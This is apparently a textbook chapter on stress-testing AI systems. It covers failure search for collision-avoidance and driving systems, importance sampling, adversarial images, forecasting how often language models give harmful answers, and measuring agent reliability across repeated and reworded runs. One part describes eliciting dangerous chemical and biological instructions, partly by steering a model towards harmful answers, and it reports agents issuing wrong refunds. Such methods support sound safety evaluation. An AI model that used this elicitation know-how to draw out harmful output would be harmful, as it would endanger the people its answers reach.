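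A developer replacing one system with another also wants to know where the new one is worse. The differential version of the method runs each system in its own simulator, side by side and with the same seeds. The reward increases when the new system fails or comes close to failing, and decreases when the old one does. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. On 28 of these paths, ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it alerts pilots later, which avoids many unnecessary warnings but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

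Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the totals of 28 and 39 agree with random simulation, which also favoured ACAS X. But the totals are weak evidence about safety, because several paths from one starting position may be versions of the same event. The 28 paths came from only 10 positions and the 39 from 22. Random simulation is better than the differential search for learning which system is safer overall, but the search is better at finding situations where the safer system does worse.

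### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, object that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. In their test scene, with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing, pedestrians caused all 25 failures the search returned, typically by walking up to a car that had already stopped. Both problems come from the reward, which counts any crash regardless of who caused it and gives the agent nothing extra for finding a different kind.

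Corso and colleagues changed the definition of a failure to exclude unavoidable crashes. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that includes a minimum safe distance based on speeds, reaction times and braking. They assumed an instant reaction and braking at 0.7 g, so a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second needs 9.0 metres to stop for a standing pedestrian (11.1² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.8)). When two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways, the rules specify how each must respond. A crash counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a set share of the run.

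With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. With the new reward, it had broken the rules in every crash, and in most crashes it had done so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it, a fault that an engineer can fix.

To reduce repetition, Corso and colleagues rewarded the agent for failures whose paths lay far from those it had already found. With the same number of search steps, the 25 failures now included 4 in which the lead car braked too little and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. Pedestrians still caused the other 15. Because the search now rewards variety as well as likelihood, it may no longer return the most likely failure. The researchers tested the two changes separately and left combining them to later work.

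### From the likeliest failure to a failure rate

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other single failure. It does not limit the total probability of failure, since ten thousand different failure paths, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to a failure rate of 1%. The limit is wrong if the search stopped at a local maximum or if the probability model is inaccurate.

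Small changes to the probability model can greatly change the estimated likelihood of a failure. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, with bell-shaped variation around that course, and they acknowledge that real behaviour may depend on factors such as the pedestrian's attention. If a crash requires a pedestrian to accelerate at 0.3 metres per second squared for ten steps in a row, doubling the assumed standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.2 makes that path about 400 billion times more likely under the model.

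An oversimplified simulator can also produce failures that would never happen in reality. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search a simplified simulator first, then try to reproduce each failure in a detailed one, starting near the end of the failure path and working backwards. They discard failures that they cannot reproduce after repeated attempts. In one test, the simplified simulator rounded every quantity to one decimal place. They found a failure in the detailed simulator after 2,840 steps when they reused what the agent had learned in the simplified one, compared with 46,800 steps when they searched from scratch.

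### Importance sampling

A tester can estimate the total failure rate, p, by running random simulations and counting the failures. On average, n runs produce np failures. For rare failures, the count typically varies by about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% requires np = 100. If the true rate is one in a million, that means 100 million runs, which would take more than three years at one run per second.

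Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws runs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, and multiplies each failure by the ratio of its real probability to its probability under q. The estimate is

(1/n) × sum over the n runs of [ p(x) / q(x) ] × h(x),

where h(x) is 1 if run x fails and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the road-sign detector fails only when heavy rain, low sun and dirt on the lens occur together, and that each occurs independently in 1% of scenes. The detector then fails in one scene in a million.

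- The tester simulates each condition half the time, so all three occur in 1/8 of the runs.
- Each failure gets the weight (0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008.
- The expected estimate is 1/8 × 0.000008 = 0.000001, which is the true rate.
- The relative error is √(7/n), so 700 runs are enough for an error of 10%.

So few runs are needed because the tester already knew which conditions cause the failure. The best proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, and one run would be enough, but constructing that proposal requires already knowing that rate. In practice, testers can search for failures to help decide which conditions to make more frequent.

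The method becomes unreliable when the proposal generates some of the failures too rarely or never. Suppose the detector also misses signs with bullet holes, which cause one failure in 100,000 scenes. If the tester's simulator never generates such signs, the estimate stays at one in a million, although the true rate is eleven times higher. The usual error calculation doesn't reveal the problem, because the results of the 700 runs vary little. If the simulator generates a damaged sign once in ten million runs, the estimate is correct on average but useless in practice. Nearly every test of 700 runs would contain no damaged sign. In a test that did contain one, that failure would have a weight of 100, and the estimated failure rate would be about 14%.

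As a precaution, the tester can draw a share of the runs, say 10%, from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so one unexpected failure distorts the estimate less. This doesn't help the tester find the damaged signs, which would still appear only about once in a million runs.

### Whether adversarial inputs are freak events

A common objection to stress tests based on small pixel changes is that the failures they find would almost never occur by chance. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) measures how far this is true. The method starts with a change to an image, with direction v, that makes a classifier err. It then draws random noise, adds κ times v to it, and scales the result to the size of the original change. The result is pure noise when κ = 0 and approaches the original change as κ grows. The error rate at each κ shows whether the classifier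 fails across a wide region or only at an isolated spot.

Rossolini's reference point is κ = D^(1/4), where D is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so κ is just under 20. The random part is typically √D long, or about 388, so the push towards the adversarial change is only about a twentieth as long. Rossolini chose this value partly by experiment, because above it the images most at risk soon differ from those most at risk from pure noise.

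The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 photographs, with each pixel value changing by at most 4 steps out of 255.

| Search method | Images where it finds an error | Error rate at κ = D^(1/4) | κ needed for a 25% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 |
| Gradient ascent, 1 large step | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
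| Rossolini's method | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |

The 20-step search is the best method for proving that failures exist, but the worst for finding failures that resemble noise. Rossolini's own method averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the image at each step, which leads it towards wider regions of failure. Even its 10.6% overstates the risk from pure noise, since κ is still above zero. In a separate test, Rossolini tried up to 700,000 random changes per image. Unless the allowed change was large, this found errors in far fewer images than the adversarial methods did. If none of the 700,000 changes causes an error, the 3/n rule puts the image's error rate under such noise at no more than about four in a million.

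The objection is therefore largely right about small pixel changes and random noise. The success rate of an adversarial search is not a good estimate of how often sensor noise will cause errors. Rossolini recommends reporting the risk near random noise alongside that success rate. He also found that, at low κ, the classifier already had low confidence on most of the high-risk images, so a warning based on confidence might catch many of them.

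Noise that treats every pixel alike does not represent conditions such as fog and glare, which change many pixels together. A failure that is very rare under pixel noise may be common in seasons with frequent fog or glare. A tester who searches over physical conditions has to estimate how often those conditions occur on the road.

### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. From a few hundred test queries, they forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger deployment:

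1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high against the score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, and convert the scores back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three general shapes for the tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the plot a straight line. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.4 to the score.

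| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.8 | 0.24% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.6 | 16% | Forecast |

The overall risk can be high even if no single query has a high elicitation probability, because many low ones add up.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

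In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so the real risk is higher. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a key term. The forecasts remained accurate, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. All the forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and this assumption fails when users adapt their requests to the model. Search has different weaknesses, since it may find behaviour too rare ever to occur in use or miss harmful behaviour that users will encounter.

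Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replace the fixed sentence with importance sampling. They sample answers from an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding a vector to its internal activity that shifts it towards harmful answers. They then use another model to identify the harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it.

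The weights can become extreme because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 5% on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. Angell and colleagues therefore consider proposals in which the unsafe version writes only the first part of the answer and the original model finishes it, so the later tokens don't affect the weight. They can also blend the two models' probabilities at every token, so the proposal can produce anything the original can.

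Angell and colleagues estimated how likely five fairly small open models were to give harmful answers to 313 harmful requests. Their estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with plain sampling of 10,000 answers, and they report that 500 samples can be enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms, because a plain estimate of one in 10,000 rests on a single harmful answer. They also left out queries for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12, which plain sampling at this scale cannot confirm, since 10,000 harmless answers only show that a probability is below about three in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's parameters.

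Angell and colleagues then tested whether such estimates predict the risk on new queries. If a share F of queries has a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. For example, this chance is 99.3% when F = 99.9% and n = 5,000. They took 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests, estimated F from a random 30% of them, and found that the formula predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well.

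This test is much easier than the one used by Jones and colleagues, who extrapolated to deployments up to a thousand times larger than their test sets. Here the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and paraphrases of the same request almost certainly fell in both. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion a day would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

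## Testing language models and agents by repetition and rewording

Asking a language model each question once, in one wording, cannot show how much its success varies. The model writes its answer one token at a time, usually picking each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most probable token, because rounding errors on the provider's servers change with the load. Answers also vary because users phrase the same request differently. Each question therefore has its own probability of success, just as each query had its own probability of a harmful answer in the forecasts of rare behaviour.

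### Any try, every try and the worst wording

Pass@k is the share of questions that the model gets right at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share it gets right in all k runs. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p and the runs are independent, its probability of getting that question right at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its probability of getting it right every time is p^k.

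The table compares two models that are both right 97% of the time on a single try. Model C has a 97% chance of being right on every question. Model D is always right on 97% of the questions and always wrong on the other 3%.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 97% | 97% |
| Any of ten tries | 1 − 0.03^10, almost 100% | 97% |
| All of ten tries | 0.97^10 = 74% | 97% |

The gap between the score for one try and the score for all tries shows whether the failures are spread over many questions or confined to a few. Trying again can help a user of Model C who can recognise a wrong answer, but it will not help with Model D.

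For worst-wording success, the allowed set is a list of wordings with the same meaning. The tester finds the lowest success rate among the wordings of each question and averages these rates over the questions. Suppose a question has four wordings, with success rates of 100%, 100%, 90% and 40%. The average is 82.5% and the worst-wording success is 40%. The chance that every run succeeds is 36% if each wording is run once, and under 2% if each is run four times. The word "consistent" alone could refer to any of these measures.

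Which measure matters depends on whether the user can check answers and try again. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 for 9. A programmer with good automated tests might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right would prefer GPT-6 Astra. An agent that issues refunds or deletes files cannot try again freely, because a failed attempt may already have done damage.

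### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* combines repetition with variation. The four variants in each group differ in details such as names or the layout of a picture, and may have different answers. Kelly and colleagues selected the questions in five steps:

1. They wrote questions that seemed easy, and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This left 321.
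2. They wrote four variants of each, again keeping only variants that at least one model failed, this time from a panel of seven. They found enough variants for 315 of the questions.
3. Four people answered each original question without tools, and the researchers kept the 251 that at least three people got right.
4. An audit for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys left 136 groups.
5. They dropped one variant from each group, usually the one that models passed most often unless the audit had flagged another.

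They then ran every question six times. If a model answers correctly in c of n runs, its estimated chance of answering correctly on all of k tries is the share of sets of k runs that contain no failure, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With five correct answers in six runs and k = 4, this is 5/15, or one third. A group's score is the product of the estimates for its four questions, so a single failure in 24 runs lowers the score by two thirds.

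The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and almost all its failures were like Model D's. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly in a single try and 97.5% correctly in all four tries, so it failed about a dozen questions nearly every time and was reliable on the rest. Those questions fell in about ten of the 136 groups, which accounts for most of the drop to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions it failed only sometimes.

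Choosing questions that models had failed lowers the scores. Suppose a model is always right on 9,900 of 10,000 easy questions and right 90% of the time on the other 100. Its accuracy is 99.9% on the whole pool but would be 90% on a test of only those 100 questions. The 85.8% therefore does not estimate how reliable the models are on everyday questions. A tester would need to know how many easy questions the writers discarded because every model passed them to make that estimate.

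The selection of questions may also affect the ranking. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so their answers did not influence the selection. But the panel of seven models used for the selection included three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the selection lowers the scores of Google and Anthropic models most, which may partly explain OpenAI's lead.

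The human scores have the opposite bias. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Even this figure is inflated, because the researchers used the same answers to decide which questions to keep. On all 315 candidate questions, people scored 80.3%. They answered each question only once and saw none of the variants, so no human score is comparable to the 85.8%.

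A language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second model classified 72% that way. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning did little to reduce visual errors. For Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the group score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Testers should therefore use the same effort setting as the intended application, since a lower setting may be much less reliable.

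### Twelve measures for agents

An agent can fail in more ways than a model that only answers questions. Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability along four dimensions, with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Kinds of action | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs |
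| | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Closeness of stated confidence to the actual success rate |
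| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it breaks one |

Researchers tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They made tool calls fail at random and changed the formats of dates, field names and tool responses.

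Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Stated confidence had moved closer to actual success rates, but on GAIA newer models' confidence was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Rule-breaking had become rarer, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

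Tool failures and format changes had little effect on most agents, whereas the effect of rewording varied widely. The result for tool failures may reflect the design of the test more than the robustness of the agents. The test program starts a fault in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the program then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore faces a lasting fault in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls.

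*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares clean tasks with versions that add hazards to the agent's surroundings. For the five models that did best on clean tasks, the hazards cut success from 92.9% to 46.3%. Repetition would not have recovered most of this loss. For 12 of 13 models, the rate of at least one success in four tries with the hazards was still lower than the success rate on one try without them.

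### Whether newer agents are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The final version of their paper added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the conclusion held, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The final version also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The earlier formula gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all succeed or all fail. A task with four successes in five runs now scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

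Reliability scores vary less than accuracy partly because an agent that always fails a task gets the full score for outcome consistency, so weak agents can still score high. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and the most accurate has 0.85. For someone who needs the task done, success on all tries is a more useful measure because agents get no credit for failing consistently.

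By that measure, some newer models are much better. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks twenty times each. GPT-5.2, which is also in the Princeton study, succeeded on 46.3% of single tries and scored 11.8% for succeeding on all twenty. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% and 46.9%, so its lead was 12 points on one try and 35 on all twenty. The all-of-twenty figures are slightly too high because the calculation raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, which gives a task with 19 successes a score of 0.36 instead of zero. GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, so the correction is too small to explain a difference of 35 points.

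*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found something similar for long sequences of dependent software calls. Frontier models' success rates were only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when all five tries had to succeed than on a single try, while the small GPT-5.4-mini's was 26.3 points lower. Across the models, the rate of succeeding at least once in five tries varied by only 7 points, while the rate of succeeding all five times varied by 44.

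The improvement is not general. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% on all twenty tries. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming in a game engine, the success rate was about 31 points lower when agents had to succeed on all five tries than when one success was enough. The finding of small gains is out of date for some leading models on structured business tasks, but large gaps remain elsewhere, so buyers have to measure the gap on their own tasks.

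### From worst prompts to equivalent wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured worst-wording performance in an early study, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each request, corrected them by hand, and scored each answer by its estimated chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% across all wordings, 9.4% on the worst wording of each request, and 54.9% on the best. Larger models had higher average scores, but their scores did not vary less across wordings.

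Cao and colleagues could not find a way to predict which wording would be worst for a model. Even within the Llama family, models had the same worst wording in only 2% of cases, and neither the predictability of the text to a model nor the model's internal activity reliably identified the bad wordings. A tester therefore has to try the wordings on the model in question and cannot reuse a list of bad prompts from another model.

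A gap between the best and worst wordings can also arise by chance. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time however the user phrases the request. If testers sample one answer for each of eleven wordings, at least one answer will almost certainly fail, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will succeed. The measured gap would average about 98 points even though the wording had no effect.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided this by turning off random sampling. Across 13 models and four sets of factual and mathematical questions, rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, but gains on some questions offset losses on others. For GPT-3.5 on one set of factual questions, accuracy was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when taking the most common result across the wordings. Yet these two results differed on 16.5%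 of the questions, and 30.8% of the questions had wordings with conflicting results.

Most of the models in that study are now old, and rewording does not always matter. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about how models make decisions and found no statistically reliable shift in the measured behaviour of four models. That result concerns averages, so individual answers may still have changed.

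### Running the test

The number of runs per task should match how the system will be used. If an office gives an agent the same kind of job twenty times a day, a natural target is success on all twenty runs. Five runs are enough to reveal large inconsistencies but usually miss small ones, since an agent that fails a task 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing all five (0.95^5). It takes about 60 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A tester with 200 tasks could run each five times, then add 55 runs for each of the 20 tasks where failure would do the most harm, for a total of 2,100 runs. Tests should use the same sampling settings as the real application.

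Adding tasks improves the estimate of average success much more than repeating the same tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) divides the variance of one agent's scores into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. With T tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average is (0.143 + 0.040/K) / T. Running each task five times instead of once reduces this variance by 17%, while using five times as many tasks reduces it by 80%. But only repeated runs could show that the agent passed 24 tasks at least once and just 12 of them every time.

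**Rewordings.** The tester should fix the list of wordings before seeing any results.

1. Collect real users' phrasings where possible, and have a language model write more. Include different word orders, levels of formality and typing habits.
2. Remove near-copies. Faghih and colleagues dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.
3. Check the meaning in two independent ways. Faghih and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and a second model that tested whether each version logically implied the other. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used two judges and discarded a rewording if either objected, which removed 23 of 285.
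4. Have people check a sample, and every wording that turns out to be the worst for its question.

The last check matters because a search for the worst wording also finds wordings that change the question's meaning. People agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic checks on 92% to 98% of paraphrases. If 5% of rewordings change the meaning and each question has ten, about 40% of questions have at least one faulty wording (1 − 0.95^10), and the model is likely to do worst on those wordings. The Princeton study's filter removed formatting debris and very short paraphrases but would not catch a changed meaning, so some of the measured sensitivity to wording may come from lost information.

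The tester should run each wording several times, then rerun the worst one before reporting its success rate. Results for variants like those in *Humanity's First Exam* should be reported separately, because these variants are new questions with their own right answers.

**Severity.** Rabanser and colleagues weight violations 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations. An agent with low-severity violations in 8% of tasks then has a risk of 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 2% of tasks. Few companies would consider a one-in-fifty chance of deleting a customer's records equivalent to a one-in-twelve chance of a small slip. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A scale whose top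 weight is only four times its bottom weight cannot represent that difference. A better approach is to estimate the loss from each kind of failure in money or hours, report the number of failures at each severity level, and set a separate limit for severe ones. The count should include damage done during successful runs.

**Uncertainty.** Runs of the same task are not independent, so the margin of error must be based on the number of tasks, not the number of runs. A common method is the bootstrap. For the 507 business tasks, a program draws 507 tasks at random, allowing repeats and keeping each task's twenty results together, and recomputes the score. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. For GPT-5.2's single-try success rate of 46.3%, the range is 43.1% to 49.4%. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would have given a range of about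 45.3% to 47.3%, which is only about a third as wide as it should be. When questions come in groups, the program should draw whole groups.

Small task sets leave wide margins of error, however often the agent repeats the tasks. With the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of about 17 points either way, so modest differences between models on those tasks are weak evidence that one is more accurate. The number of tasks also limits what a tester can conclude about severe failures. If an agent does 200 tasks five times each without a severe violation, the 3/n rule should use the 200 tasks and not the 1,000 runs. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of such tasks would produce a severe violation within five runs.

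## Finding the worst change in population or setting

A model can do badly in a new place even without new kinds of input, because hard cases may be more common there. Suppose a developer tests a road-sign detector on scenes from one region and sorts the results by weather.

| Weather | Share of scenes | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 2% |
| Overcast | 30% | 5% |
| Rain | 15% | 12% |
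| Snow | 5% | 40% |

The average miss rate is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × 40 = 6.3%. The same detector would miss more signs in a snowier region. To find out how many more, the tester searches over distributions of weather, rather than single inputs, for the one with the highest average loss. Researchers call this distributionally robust evaluation. It keeps the model fixed, whereas distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to have a low worst-case loss over a set of distributions.

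### The worst subpopulation of a given size

If every mix of weather is allowed, the worst one is constant snow, with a miss rate of 40%. That is true but not very useful, so the tester needs a smaller allowed set. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, limit the set with a minimum share α. A distribution Q is allowed if the original data P can be split into Q and a remainder Q′, with Q making up at least a share α:

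P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, where a ≥ α.

Under this rule, no kind of weather can be more than 1/α times as common as in the original data. With α = 20%, snow can rise from 5% of scenes to at most 25%, and rain from 15% to at most 75%. The worst allowed mix contains as much as possible of the weather with the highest miss rate, then of the weather with the next highest, and so on until the shares add up to 100%.

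- **Worst fifth (α = 20%):** 25% snow and 75% rain, with a miss rate of 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 12 = 19%.
- **Worst tenth (α = 10%):** 50% snow and 50% rain, with a miss rate of 0.50 × 40 + 0.50 × 12 = 26%.

Both figures are tail averages, calculated by giving each scene the average miss rate for its weather. The 19% applies both to part of the existing data and to a place where the detector might be used.

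The tester can base α on the smallest group that matters. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use data on patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. To cover patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such group.

The tester can also start from the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α that satisfies it. Li and colleagues call this value a certificate of robustness. Suppose the developer accepts a miss rate of at most 15%. When α is between 20% and 50%, the worst subpopulation contains all the snow, all the rain and some overcast scenes, so its miss rate is

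[ 0.038 + 0.05 × (α − 0.20) ] / α.

This equals 0.15 when α = 0.28, so every subpopulation that is made up of these weather groups and contains at least 28% of the scenes has a miss rate of 15% or less. A smaller certificate is better because it covers smaller subpopulations.

The certificate covers any region where no kind of weather is more than about 3.6 times (1/0.28) as common as in the test data. A region with 20% snow has four times as much snow as the test data, so the certificate does not cover it. The detector might still be acceptable there. Its miss rate would be 11.6% if the other three kinds of weather kept their relative proportions. Despite its name, the certificate is a statistical estimate, not a proof like those from verification.

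### The dual formula

Ranking the groups works when there are only four, but a more general formula is easier to analyse and to use with continuous attributes such as age. Duchi and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use

W = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) }.

- **W** is the average loss of the worst subpopulation of share α.
- **Z** stands for the attributes that define the groups, in this case the weather.
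- **μ(Z)** is the average loss over all cases with the same attributes, such as 40% for snow.
- **η** (eta) is a threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest.
- **max(μ(Z) − η, 0)** is the amount by which a group's loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not.
- **1/α** converts an average over all cases into an average over the worst share.

Mathematicians call this the dual of the original problem. It replaces a search over every possible mix with a search over one number. For the worst fifth of the weather data, the calculation gives:

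| η | Average excess over η | η + 5 × average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.05 × 38 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.30 × 3 = 4.3% | 23.5% |
| 5% | 0.05 × 35 + 0.15 × 7 = 2.8% | 19% |
| 12% | 0.05 × 28 = 1.4% | 19% |
| 20% | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0% | 25% |

The minimum is 19%, as before. Any η from 5% to 12% reaches it, because a threshold in that range separates snow and rain from the other weather. If the group error rates are correct, a badly chosen η can only overestimate the worst-case error.

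### Choosing the attributes

If the tester ignores the weather and picks the worst 20% of scenes individually, the miss rate rises from 19% to 31.5%. Errors occur in 6.3% of all scenes, and all of them fit into the worst 20%, so the miss rate there is 6.3 / 20 = 31.5%.

Duchi and colleagues consider this kind of selection too pessimistic because it treats a high loss on a scene as a lasting weakness, even if the loss occurred by chance and the detector usually handles such scenes well. A new region may have more snow, but its roads will not consist of exactly the scenes the detector happened to miss.

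Attributes that are too coarse cause the opposite problem. If the tester records only whether a scene is wet or dry, rain and snow become one group with a miss rate of 19%. The miss rate for the worst tenth then falls from 26% to 19%, and the result no longer shows that the system does worse in snow. Adding detail can raise the worst-case miss rate but cannot lower it. For the worst fifth, the rate can rise no higher than 31.5%, the figure obtained by selecting individual errors.

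Combinations of attributes often matter more than single ones. Li and colleagues studied models that classify land use in satellite photographs and found that performance was similar across regions and across years, but varied substantially across combinations of the two. Checking each attribute separately would have missed this. Testers should therefore consider combinations of all attributes that could plausibly become more or less common in use, but should not include the outcome of each individual case as an attribute.

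### Estimating the loss for patients who are all different

For four kinds of weather, the tester can simply count the errors in each. Patients with different ages, weights and genes are harder, since hardly any two have the same attributes and each supplies only one observed loss. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the attributes:

1. Take data that the first model did not train on, and divide them into several parts.
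2. Set one part aside. Use the others to train the second model, and to find the predicted loss above which the worst share α lies.
3. Apply the dual formula to the second model's predictions for the part set aside.
4. Correct the result. For the cases above the threshold, add up the actual loss minus the predicted loss, and divide by α times the number of cases in the part.
5. Repeat with each part in turn, and average the results.

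An estimate that skips step 4 is called a plug-in estimate because it treats the predictions as true. Statisticians call the correction in step 4 debiasing. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which studies how to find subgroups for which a model has deteriorated, also recommends debiasing because plug-in estimates do not give valid statistical tests.

Suppose the second model predicts an average loss of 24% for the fifth of patients it considers worst, but their actual average loss is 20%. The correction subtracts 4 points, so the final estimate is 20%. The second model chooses the subpopulation, and the estimate is that group's actual average loss. If the model chooses badly, the estimate will tend to be too low, because no subpopulation of that size can have a higher average loss than the worst one. A worst case found by searching also tends to understate the true worst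 loss, for the same reason.

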